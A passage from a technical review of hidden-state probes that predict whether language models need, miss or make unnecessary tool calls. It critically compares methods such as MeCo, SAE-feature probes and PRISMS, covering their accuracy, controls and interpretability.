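Yeats and colleagues read the hidden state after the model has finished writing the call. By then it can reflect the arguments the model has chosen, so a probe may be able to detect a wrong date or a missing parameter. This method also works for unnecessary calls, as long as the application waits for the probe's output before running the tool.

A probe at the last token of the prompt gives a score at every decision point, whatever the model does next. When the model misses a call, a probe that reads finished tool calls has nothing to read. Applying that probe to the last token of the direct answer wouldn't help, because it was trained only on tool calls labelled correct or incorrect, and its training provides no basis for scoring ordinary prose. The model has also already written the answer by that point.

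### Training data and running time

Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, depending on the model, with only 90 training examples. The range rose to 0.88 to 0.94 with 450 examples and 0.89 to 0.96 with all 900. Each example requires one attempt at a task without tools and a check of the answer, so the labels are easy to produce when a program can do the checking.

The test tasks closely resemble the 90 training examples, so needing so few is less impressive than it sounds. The 90 are a random tenth of the training set, with about two examples for each of the 45 combinations of environment and difficulty level, and the test tasks come from the same 45 combinations. A company whose agents do a different kind of work would need examples of that work.

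Running the probe adds 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds per task. Sun and colleagues put the forward pass over the prompt at 10 to 100 milliseconds and each generated token at 5 to 50 milliseconds. The probe therefore takes less time than generating a single token, whereas asking the model to reason about whether it needs a tool requires generating many tokens.

### MeCo, an earlier detector

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented MeCo, a detector built from hidden states, a year earlier. MeCo learns from the difference between two instructions, while Sun and colleagues' probes learn from a model's measured failures.

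The team had a proprietary language model write questions and, for each one, a "Yes" or "No" on whether answering it required a tool, with a short explanation. They then ran these texts through an open-weight model twice, once with an instruction to act as an assistant with strong "meta-cognition", constantly aware of its limitations, and once with an instruction to act as an assistant that was often unaware of them. At each token of the answer, they subtracted the hidden state under the second instruction from the one under the first.

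Next, they reversed the sign of every other difference, so that the differences would vary most along the direction separating the two instructions. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction of greatest variation at each layer. Each token in an answer supplies one pair of hidden states, so collecting 256 pairs takes fewer than ten questions.

To use MeCo, the application asks the model whether it needs a tool. MeCo takes the hidden state of the first word of the reply, "Yes" or "No", and measures how far it lies along the learned direction at one layer. Li and colleagues rejected the usual averaging over layers because scores from different layers have different ranges. Scores for "Yes" and "No" aren't comparable either, so each word has its own threshold. MeCo changes a "Yes" that scores below its threshold to "No", and a "No" that scores above its threshold to "Yes".

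They report that the direction classifies held-out examples almost perfectly, but this test measures whether it can identify which of the two instructions the model received, which is little evidence that it can predict tool need. The accuracy on MetaTool, the benchmark of 1,040 queries, is more informative. The table compares MeCo with the model's own answer and with a simpler method that puts a threshold on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The longer prompt adds reasons for using tools and five worked examples.

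| Model | Prompt | Model's own answer | Threshold on "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Short | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Long | 61.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Short | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 84.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Short | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Long | 69.0% | 71.2% | 75.4% |

MeCo is ahead in every row, but its lead over the simple threshold varies from 0.6 to 11.3 points. For Llama-3-70B, writing a better prompt helped more than MeCo. Fine-tuning the models on 4,000 examples raised the accuracy of their own answers to between 77.7% and 89.2%, and MeCo then added only 0.5 to 3.5 points.

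Li and colleagues describe MeCo's advantage as consistent. This is fair for models that haven't been fine-tuned, where MeCo beat the simple threshold in 23 of 24 comparisons on their six-task benchmark. After fine-tuning, it won 18, tied one and lost five. Four of the six tasks had only 200 or 300 test questions each, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of questions about whether to look something up, the simple threshold raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 75%, and MeCo raised it to 76%.

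MetaTool's labels also limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The labels ignore differences between models, and some look wrong. One of the five examples in the long prompt gives "No" as the correct answer for "How's the weather in London right now?" MeCo also has a practical drawback, because it requires asking the model an extra question, and Cheng and colleagues found that such a question often changes whether the model then calls a tool.

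### Need, difficulty or type of task

A probe could reach a high AUROC by detecting something simpler than the model's own chance of failing. The scores within each difficulty level rule out one such explanation, that the probe can only tell easy tasks from hard ones. If that were true, its AUROC within each of the three levels would be about 0.5, but the actual values are between 0.83 and 0.96.

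Each difficulty level, though, mixes tasks from 15 environments. Suppose a model solved every medium task in ten of them and none in the other five. A probe that only recognised the environment would then have an AUROC of 1 on medium tasks, without any information about individual questions. Something similar may happen with hard tasks, because a lucky guess is likely on a primality question but almost impossible on the year of an invented treaty. A probe that gave every primality question a lower score than every question about an invented treaty would have quite a high AUROC on those questions.

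The wording of When2Tool's tasks contains other clues. All the hash algorithms in the hard tasks have "custom" in their names, the hard ciphers have names like "scramble1", and the hard statistics questions list 20 to 30 numbers where the easy ones list three to five. A classifier given only the text could learn these patterns, but Sun and colleagues don't report results for one. Their closest control is a probe trained on easy versus hard tasks, which did slightly worse than the need probe at one threshold. At other thresholds the two probes made different numbers of calls, and neither was better throughout. Sun and colleagues say this doesn't show that their probe is independent of surface cues.

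*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar probe, also at the last token of the prompt, that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, while a predictor that used only a surface cue, the length of the prompt, got 0.657. Guessing would get 0.5, so length alone achieves about 40% of the probe's improvement over guessing.

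Type of task needs its own control, because a probe could score well just by recognising it. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes suitable controls for probes that predict the difficulty of planning problems. Its probes are trained on all types of task except one and tested on the one left out, so recognising a familiar type can't help them. They must also beat a baseline that predicts difficulty from problem type alone, and a run with shuffled labels checks that they aren't fitting noise. Sun and colleagues held out some environments, but they don't report a baseline that predicts from the environment alone.

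Difficulty is harder to separate from need, because under their labelling rule a task needs a tool exactly when it is too difficult for that model. The probe could instead be detecting general difficulty, which is whatever makes a question hard for people or for models in general. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that most studies predicting a model's success from its hidden states don't control for problem difficulty.

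Probes can easily read general difficulty from a model's internal states. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models with mathematical and coding problems. On competition mathematics, the probes' predictions correlated with human difficulty ratings at about 0.88. They were much worse at predicting difficulty estimated from language models' performance. After further reinforcement learning on one model, the probe for human-rated difficulty became stronger and the probe for model-based difficulty became weaker. A probe for tool need also relies on labels from model performance, so it would be wise to retest it after any model update.

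*It's the Problem, Not the Path* cites some evidence on the other side. Lugoloobi and others found that probes reading the model's hidden states on the prompt, before it answered, did better than predictors using only the question's text. They concluded that hidden states encode how difficult a question is for the particular model.

A more direct test would use tasks that one model can solve without tools and another can't. Qwen3-1.7B solves 37.0% of the easy test tasks without tools and Qwen3-32B solves 82.8%, so their labels must differ on at least 45.8% of these tasks. If a probe on Qwen3-32B's hidden states predicted Qwen3-1.7B's failures as well as it predicted Qwen3-32B's, it would probably be detecting properties of the question. Sun and colleagues have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

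### Need or general uncertainty

A probe might also detect only that the model is unsure of its answer. Sun and colleagues compared their Qwen3-4B probe with three simpler signals. The first was the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100. The second was the probability that it would answer "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools. The third was the probability that its reply would open with a tool call. Each signal determined whether the model's reply began with a sentence committing it to a direct answer or one committing it to a tool call. Each cell below gives accuracy and the average number of calls per task. A higher cutoff makes direct answers more common.

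| Signal | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 89.5%, 1.03 | 89.5%, 1.03 | 82.4%, 0.52 | 78.2%, 0.36 |
| Probability of "No" | 87.1%, 0.76 | 85.5%, 0.62 | 81.4%, 0.50 | 77.5%, 0.36 |
| Probability of a tool call | 85.6%, 0.76 | 82.9%, 0.60 | 78.4%, 0.45 | 75.2%, 0.32 |
| Need probe | 90.4%, 0.76 | 88.5%, 0.58 | 84.8%, 0.46 | 74.7%, 0.29 |

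The cutoffs are score quantiles for the first three signals and probabilities for the probe, so the fair comparison is between cells with similar numbers of calls. At 0.76 calls per task, accuracy with the probe is 3.3 points higher than with the probability of "No" and 4.8 points higher than with the probability of a tool call. The advantage disappears at the highest cutoff, where the probe triggers the fewest calls and has the lowest accuracy. Stated confidence gives little control over the number of calls, because the model gives the same number for so many tasks that the first two cutoffs have identical results.

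This is good evidence that the probe adds something to the model's stated confidence. But the probe was trained on 900 labelled tasks, while the other signals weren't trained on any. If Qwen3-4B is always overconfident about hash functions, the probe can learn to correct for that, but a single cutoff on confidence can't. A fairer test would compare the probe with a classifier trained on the confidence scores and the type of task, using the same 900 labels.

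*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to such a test, but for difficulty rather than tool need. It compares a difficulty probe with the entropy of the model's first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The probe's score still correlated with difficulty after controls for prompt length and topic. Entropy alone predicted difficulty much less well than the probe, and adding entropy to the probe's score improved the prediction very little for two of the models. Such a probe therefore probably detects more than uncertainty about the next word.

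Tool need may not be a single property. A trillion-scale multiplication and a question about an invented treaty are both labeled 1, although one needs a calculator and the other a search, and a linear probe has to place both on the same side of one boundary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) notes that most work on tools and hidden states has studied yes-or-no decisions like this one, and examines whether hidden states also encode which capabilities a question requires.

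## Detecting tool need from a small set of features

Tatsat and Shater use sparse features that a person can look up, even though this makes their need probe less accurate. They argue that a bank has to audit warnings, escalate them and trace failures to a cause, and that a score alone helps little with any of this. Accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower for GPT-OSS 20B and 9.6 points lower for Gemma 3 27B, so the features need to be quite informative to justify the loss.

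### Building the probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut a recorded agent run at a decision point, leaving out everything that came afterwards, and run the model over the text.
2. At several layers, average the hidden states of the last 32 tokens.
3. Encode each average with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that other researchers have trained for that layer and released publicly.
4. Join the features from all the layers and keep those that best separate steps labelled "tool required" from the rest.
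5. Fit a logistic regression on the features that remain.

For layer $\ell$, the second and third steps are:

$$\tilde{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{t} h_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} \tilde{h}^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the product measures how far the averaged state lies along each direction. The function $\phi$ then sets all but the strongest values to zero. The result $z$ replaces the hidden state in the usual formula, $p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$.

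Tatsat and Shater read six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma. They don't name the GPT-OSS autoencoders, but their feature numbers would fit a set listed on Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page, which has about 131,000 features per layer. The GPT-OSS probe keeps 200 features, out of nearly 800,000 across the six layers if they used that set. The Gemma probe keeps 2,000.

The two probes also penalize their weights differently. The GPT-OSS probe uses the lasso, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The Gemma probe uses the elastic net, which tends to spread weight across features that rise and fall together.

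### The cost in accuracy

The table shows results on held-out Nemotron steps, where "tool required" means the recorded agent called a tool next. Tatsat and Shater give no confusion matrix for the raw Gemma probe.

| Model and input | Correct "no tool" | False alarms | Undetected needs | Correct "tool required" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, SAE features | 741 | 225 | 267 | 760 | 75.3% |
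| GPT-OSS, raw hidden states | 763 | 170 | 183 | 819 | 81.8% |
| Gemma, SAE features | 610 | 284 | 236 | 691 | 71.4% |
| Gemma, raw hidden states | – | – | – | – | 81.0% |

All four probes do better than always answering "tool required", which would be right about 51% of the time for either model. But the SAE probe makes about a third more errors than the raw probe on GPT-OSS, and about 50% more on Gemma. On GPT-OSS, the SAE probe has both lower recall than the raw probe (74% vs. 82%) and a higher false-alarm rate (23% vs. 18%), so changing the threshold is unlikely to close the gap.

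The two GPT-OSS probes were tested on slightly different sets of steps, 1,935 for the raw probe and 1,993 for the SAE probe. If the smaller set is part of the larger, the 58 missing steps can't explain the difference in accuracy, because the raw probe would still reach 79.4% even if it got all of them wrong.

The cause of the loss is less clear. An SAE discards some of the information in a hidden state, but keeping only 200 features discards far more, and Tatsat and Shater don't report how accuracy changes as they keep more. They don't recommend SAE features for accuracy. On the Berkeley leaderboard, which they used to test transfer, neither input was consistently better.

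Tatsat and Shater trained a second probe to rate the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. Its accuracy on SAE features was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. This is much higher than the need probe's accuracy, but only slightly above the 88.8% and 86.7% that always answering "low" would get, because most calls are simple lookups. The probe is still useful because it identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, whereas always answering "low" would identify none. It is weak on medium-risk calls, getting 24 of 42 right for GPT-OSS and 21 of 45 for Gemma. The researchers assigned the risk levels by matching keywords in tool names, so a call's label doesn't depend on its arguments. A search is labelled low-risk and sending an email high-risk, whatever the query or message contains.

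### What the features describe

These are the five features that Tatsat and Shater list first for each need probe:

| GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Mathematical expressions, numbers | Punctuation, numbers, list sequences |
| Numbers and numerical data | Numerical data: quantities, years |
| Legal and formal language | Very common words, punctuation |
| Numerical values, sequences | Professional training, evaluative terms |
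| Coordinates, measurements | Nouns: projects, systems, structures |

Most of the labels describe numbers, punctuation or style, and none mentions tools, missing information or uncertainty. Numbers are common in questions that require a calculator or a price lookup, so these features may help the probe by indicating the topic. If so, the probe would raise false alarms on numerical questions that the model can answer directly, and would miss requests that contain no numbers but ask for something the model can't know. A reviewer who receives a warning with the explanation "numbers and numerical data" also learns little that isn't obvious from the prompt.

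The list does not show whether each feature raises or lowers the score. A feature for numbers could have a negative weight, for instance because numbers often appear when a tool has already returned its result. An auditor would need both each feature's label and the sign of its weight.

The labels are uncertain. A language model wrote them, and Tatsat and Shater describe them as aids to reading the tables, not definitive names. Two of the five GPT-OSS features, "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements", are also among the top five for the risk probe, so they aren't specific to tool need. Public labels can be much less helpful. For one layer-23 feature of GPT-OSS, Neuronpedia gives only the label "O", with no score for how well it fits.

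Tatsat and Shater follow one financial conversation step by step and find that the need score usually falls after the first step of a request, even though the subject stays the same. This is some evidence that the probe detects more than topic.

| Request | Score at first step | Scores at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Upcoming share listings | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Johnson & Johnson's earnings dates | 0.63 | 0.16, 0.04 |
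| Brookdale's balance sheet | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| The Trade Desk's balance sheet | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Tesla's income statement | 0.88 | 0.20 |

A need probe should show this pattern if the first step fetches the data and the next one reports it. But a probe could also show it by detecting whether the latest message came from the user or from a tool, since the last 32 tokens may lie entirely within that message. Comparing the probe with a rule that expects a call after every user message would help distinguish these explanations, but Tatsat and Shater don't report that comparison.

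The paper's full list includes two requests that its shorter table omits, one for Emerson's cash flow, which scored 0.02, and one for IBM's financial ratios, which scored 0.06. The paper doesn't give the correct label for each step, so these scores may be accurate because the data was already present, or both steps may have needed a tool call and the need went undetected.

### Where the features are

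Of the 20 highest-ranked GPT-OSS features, 13 are in layer 23, the model's last layer. Four are in layer 19, one in layer 15, two in layer 11, and none in layers 3 or 7. Gemma's top features are mostly in layers 40 and 53 of 62. Tatsat and Shater suggest that the decision whether to call a tool forms in the later layers, close to the point where the model commits to a call or an answer.

This may be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. When features in different layers carry the same information, the lasso may keep only one, so a slight advantage for the last layer would be enough to fill the list with late features. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a middle layer did better than the last one for four of the six models.

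The choice of layers was also narrow. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google's researchers released their widest range of Gemma autoencoders at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. Tatsat and Shater may have examined Gemma layers 40 and 53, which match the last two depths, because a wider range of autoencoders was available there.

### Encoding an average

Researchers usually train SAEs on the hidden states of single tokens. An average of 32 hidden states may not resemble any single token's state, so the features it activates may not mean what their labels suggest.

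The averaging also favours features with moderate values at many tokens over features with high values at only a few. Before $\phi$ is applied, the encoder is linear, so a feature's value for the averaged state is the average of its values for the 32 tokens. Suppose that $\phi$ sets every value below 1 to zero. A feature with a value of 8 at one token and 0 at the other 31 would average 0.25 and be set to zero, while a feature with a value of 1.5 at every token would keep that value.

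Both sets of public autoencoders have a cutoff of this general kind. The Gemma autoencoders, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own minimum value. The GPT-OSS set on Neuronpedia uses BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest values.

Averaging could explain why the top labels are so general, because formal language or a run of numbers can affect all 32 tokens, while a phrase such as "current price" affects only a few. Tatsat and Shater chose the average as a compromise between a stable signal and a reasonable amount of computation. They don't compare it with reading the last token, or with encoding each token separately and combining the features afterwards, which would give the SAEs the kind of input they were trained on.

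### Removing features from the probe

Tatsat and Shater's ablation, which sets top features to zero and reruns the probe, covered ten held-out steps for each model.

| Model | Features removed | Predictions that flipped | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
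| Gemma | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Altering the features can't test GPT-OSS's own decision to call a tool, because the changes never go back into the model. Its tool calls would be the same whether or not the probe's prediction flipped.

The result also follows from the probe's formula. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $w_i z_i$ from the weighted sum, so the weights and feature values are enough to calculate the new score. If the sum is 1.3 and ten features contribute 2.0 to it, removing them leaves -0.7, and the score falls from 0.79 to 0.33. The experiment still measures how concentrated the weights are, but it adds no evidence about what the features represent.

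Tatsat and Shater conclude that GPT-OSS has a more concentrated signal than Gemma. Some of the difference probably comes from how they built the probes. Ten features are 5% of the GPT-OSS probe but 0.5% of the Gemma probe, and the elastic net would spread Gemma's weights even if the two models were alike. At an equal share of 10%, the difference is four flips against one, which could easily be chance with ten steps per model.

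They also report that removing random features had a negligible effect. If they drew those features from the whole SAE, removing them would have had little effect anyway, because nearly all of them would have had no weight in the probe. Random features drawn from the 200 that the probe uses would be a better control.

Tatsat and Shater leave steering the model with these features to future work, and results from Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that it may not work. In several Gemma 3 models, they counted the SAE features that were active for only one tool and found that the counts were a poor predictor of whether steering worked. Steering was ineffective in the smallest base model, even though that model had more of these features than its instruction-tuned version.

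### SAE probes on 113 other tasks

The accuracy loss on Nemotron fits a broader pattern. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline was on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The alternatives included logistic regression on the raw hidden state, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B.

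One study compared choosing from only the standard methods with choosing from those methods plus SAE probes. In both cases, it picked the method that scored best on validation data and then tested it on new examples. This avoids reporting whichever of many SAEs happened to do best on the test. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks when the option was available, and results were slightly worse on average than with the standard methods alone.

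Kantamneni and colleagues found that having the option of an SAE probe gave no average improvement with small training sets or unbalanced classes, even though relying on a few meaningful features might be expected to reduce overfitting when data is poor. Randomly flipped labels make validation data unreliable, so in that setting they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

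On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase. A reviewer who read its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to expect this.

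They also found cases of the problem suspected in the tool-need features. The best single feature for identifying headlines from the Obama administration was active on strings of numbers and had an AUROC of 0.78. A feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82 mostly responded to full stops, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with one. But the best feature for identifying places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.99 even though it was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a strange label can also be a labelling mistake.

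These examples suggest that readable features are better used to check datasets and probes than to explain individual warnings. A developer who sees full stops at the top of the list knows that something is wrong with the dataset. Similarly, the list of numbers and punctuation from Tatsat and Shater's probes is a reason to test the probes on numerical questions that need no tool.

Even this doesn't require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it scored highest, and found punctuation again. A bank could do the same with a raw need probe and keep the extra accuracy. The SAE still has some practical advantages. Its features are already labeled, and several of them can reveal separate cues, while a raw probe gives only one overall score.

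When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value across the prompt, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% once the raw probes could also learn which tokens to use. The study didn't include tool need, and the authors say it doesn't rule out other uses for SAEs, but it makes the SAE probes' loss on Nemotron look normal.

### PRISMS and single neurons

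Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, report much higher scores with even fewer features. Their method, PRISMS, uses the model's own neurons, so it needs no SAE. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes an activation $a_i$ and adds $a_i v_i$ to the hidden state, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector. PRISMS gives its probe the signed size of this addition, relative to the layer's whole feed-forward output $m$:

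$$x_i = \frac{a_i \lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

Ke and colleagues rank all neurons by the average size of their additions, once over prompts where the model fails and once over prompts where it succeeds. They merge the top 3% of each list and fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on those neurons. For unnecessary calls by Qwen3-4B, merging the lists reduces 350,208 neurons to 13,440, and the regression reduces those to 51. Both probes below use the last token of the prompt.

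| Model | Unnecessary calls: AUROC | Neurons | Missed calls: AUROC | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.980 | 60 | 0.996 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.994 | 51 | 1.000 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.995 | 83 | 1.000 | 110 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.994 | 51 | 0.997 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 107 | 0.895 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.908 | 21 | 0.927 | 16 |

The abstract gives smaller numbers, 1–2 neurons for missed calls and 2–16 for unnecessary ones, which come from a separate search for the sparsest probe that could still detect the signal. The working detectors use the numbers in the table.

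The task is easier than predicting tool need on Nemotron. Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only the prompts where the model failed all eight times or not at all. For Qwen3-4B's unnecessary calls, this removed 22 of 177 test prompts. The removed prompts are presumably the hardest to predict, and a deployed detector would have to score them too.

The unnecessary calls studied here are those the model makes when the prompt offers either no tool or one that doesn't suit the request. Using an available calculator for 12 + 7 isn't covered. Qwen3-4B made unnecessary calls on 53% of the prompts with no tool and 1% of those with an unsuitable one. If nearly all the consistent failures are in the first group, a rule that only checks whether the prompt offers a tool would reach an AUROC of about 0.87. The early layers already give about 0.94, which fits the idea that much of the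 signal is easy to see in the prompt. The full detector's 0.994 is clearly better than the rule, but its lead over the rule is much smaller than its lead over chance (0.5).

Ke and colleagues also built detectors from random neurons, drawn from the same layers and in the same numbers as the selected ones, and these detectors were almost as good. With 45 random neurons, the average AUROC for Qwen3-4B's unnecessary calls was 0.989, compared with 0.996 for 45 selected ones. The information is so widely copied across the network that detectors can recover it from many different small sets of neurons.

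This redundancy is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect the neurons. When a version of the probe that uses all of Qwen3-4B's neurons was refitted with only the random seed changed, 12 of the top 100 neurons for unnecessary calls stayed in the top 100, as did 36 of those for missed calls. An explanation based on the list for unnecessary calls would therefore have depended mostly on the seed. Ke and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they don't label the neurons. Tatsat and Shater don't report whether their 200 features would stay the same with a different seed.

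Unlike Tatsat and Shater, Ke and colleagues also changed neurons while the model was running. Changing the neurons with the largest probe weights had an effect on tool calls that couldn't be distinguished from that of the controls. Directions built from the larger set of several thousand neurons did change how often the model called tools. So adjusting the features that best predict an error won't necessarily prevent it.

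The small probe's advantage in detecting tool need is uncertain. On the When2Tool benchmark with Qwen3-4B, Ke and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.934 for PRISMS with 151 neurons, and 0.880 for their reproduction of Sun and colleagues' probe with 94,720 inputs. But Sun and colleagues reported 0.948 for that probe, which is higher than the PRISMS result. The labels may explain the difference. Ke and colleagues describe When2Tool's labels as the same for every model, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their probe on each model's own failures.

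When a model reasons before acting, a reading at the end of the prompt can come too early. With Qwen3's reasoning mode on, the AUROC for detecting the 4B model's unnecessary calls rose from 0.61 at the end of the prompt to 0.79 at the end of the reasoning, but for the 8B model it fell from 0.93 to 0.74. Reasoning also made unnecessary calls so rare that few were left to test on. For missed calls, the AUROC for all four Qwen3 models was already at least 0.94 at the end of the prompt, and it rose to at least 0.99 at the end of the reasoning. Tatsat and Shater's probe can also take its reading too early, because it leaves out everything GPT-OSS generates at the current step, including any reasoning about whether to call a tool.

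## Separating the need for a tool from the intention to call it

Ke and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error. A more general detector combines a probe for whether a tool is needed with a score for the model's intention to call one, and raises a warning when the two disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that probes can often read both need and intention from a model's hidden states. They also claim, on much weaker evidence, that most errors happen because models recognise the need for a tool but don't act on it.

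### Two scores and two warnings

A need probe alone is a poor detector of missed calls, because models often call a tool when they need one. Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 578 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems and used it on 438 of them. Even a perfect need probe would raise 578 alerts to find the 140 missed calls, so about three in four alerts would be false. An action probe alone can't detect missed or unnecessary calls, because it only predicts whether the model will call the tool, not whether it needs to.

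With both scores, high need and low intention warn of a missed call, and low need and high intention warn of an unnecessary one.

The intention score doesn't always require a probe. Many models open a tool call with a special marker, so Cheng and colleagues compare the probability of that marker, $p_{\text{tool}}$, with the probability of the likeliest other token, $p_{\text{other}}$:

$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p_{\text{tool}}}{p_{\text{tool}} + p_{\text{other}}}$$

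Suppose that a detector with both thresholds at 0.5 gets these scores:

| Request | Need score | $p_{\text{tool}}$ | $p_{\text{other}}$ | $P(\text{call})$ | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live price of a share | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Missed call |
| 12 + 7 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | Unnecessary call |

$P(\text{call})$ is above 0.5 exactly when the marker is the most likely next token, so it suits models that always choose the most likely token, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests. A model that samples from its token probabilities would open a call on 12 + 7 with probability 0.60, not 0.80. The formula also gives a low score to a model that writes "I'll look that up" before calling a tool, and to a reasoning model that hasn't finished reasoning. An action probe can cover these cases because its labels record what the model eventually did.

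### Reading need and action from the same states

Cheng and colleagues trained their action probes at the same layers and tokens as their need probes, changing only the labels. In nearly every model, the action probes reached an MCC of at least 0.4 over most of these positions, on both arithmetic and TruthfulQA. They did best in late layers near the end of the question.

The result at the last token is unsurprising, since the model's score for the opening marker is a weighted sum of the values in that token's final hidden state, after some rescaling. The probes could also predict the action several tokens earlier, which is more informative.

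The next step was to compare the directions of the two probes. The cosine of the angle between their weight vectors is

$$\cos(w_{\text{need}}, w_{\text{action}}) = \frac{w_{\text{need}} \cdot w_{\text{action}}}{\lVert w_{\text{need}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{action}} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that the two directions should line up if the model's assessment of need determined its action. The directions partly lined up in some middle layers, especially in the two Qwen models on arithmetic, but their cosine was close to zero at the last token in late layers.

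The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where the team probed all 80 layers for the last five tokens:

| | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the need probe's MCC was at least 0.4 | 86.25% | 39.50% |
| Positions where the action probe's MCC was at least 0.4 | 98.75% | 90.25% |
| Cosine at the last token, last layer | -0.018 | 0.026 |
| Average cosine at the last token, layers 61–80 | -0.041 | 0.078 |

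Larger models may of course behave differently in other respects, but this is good evidence that the geometry isn't peculiar to small ones.

### What a near-zero cosine means

Cheng and colleagues say this geometry explains why models call tools at the wrong times. Part of it is just what the labels would lead one to expect. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the correlation between needing the calculator and calling it is only

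$$\frac{438 \cdot 1896 - 140 \cdot 1526}{\sqrt{578 \cdot 3422 \cdot 1964 \cdot 2036}} \approx 0.22$$

Across the eight combinations of model and task, the correlation between the need and call labels ranges from about -0.07 to 0.23. Probes trained on such weakly related labels tend to have weakly aligned directions, so the small cosine between them partly reflects the mismatch between when the model needs a tool and when it calls one. The drop in cosine from the middle layers to the late ones is more interesting, because the labels are the same at every layer and their correlation can't explain it.

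Plain cosine is also a poor measure of whether two probes detect the same thing. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated entries, the first with variance 9 and the second with variance 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, -1) have a cosine of 0, but the correlation between their scores is (9 - 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8, because the first entry, which both probes weight equally, varies much more than the second.

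In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a version of cosine similarity that takes this variation into account. They trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements and tested how well the similarity between two probes predicted whether one would work on the other's data. The adjusted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for plain cosine. In one of their simulations, plain cosine accounted for only 1%.

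A probe's weights may also differ in direction from the difference between its two class averages, because training gives some entries weight only to cancel noise in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two directions in 150 probes on two models and found a median cosine of 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. So the average shift that goes with needing a tool could be closer to the shift that goes with calling one than the probes' weights suggest.

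Near-zero cosines between probes are common. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes for six properties in five models and found an average absolute cosine below 0.06 in every model. Cheng and colleagues' figures are therefore typical of probes for different labels. A better test would be to correlate the need and action scores at each layer. Cheng and colleagues' plot of need scores against $P(\text{call})$ is close to this test and shows many cases where the two strongly disagree.

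### Where the errors arise

To find the source of the errors, Cheng and colleagues traced each problem from its need label to the need probe's output and then to the model's action. They took the probe's output at the last token and last layer as the model's "cognition". For a problem that requires a tool, there are four possibilities:

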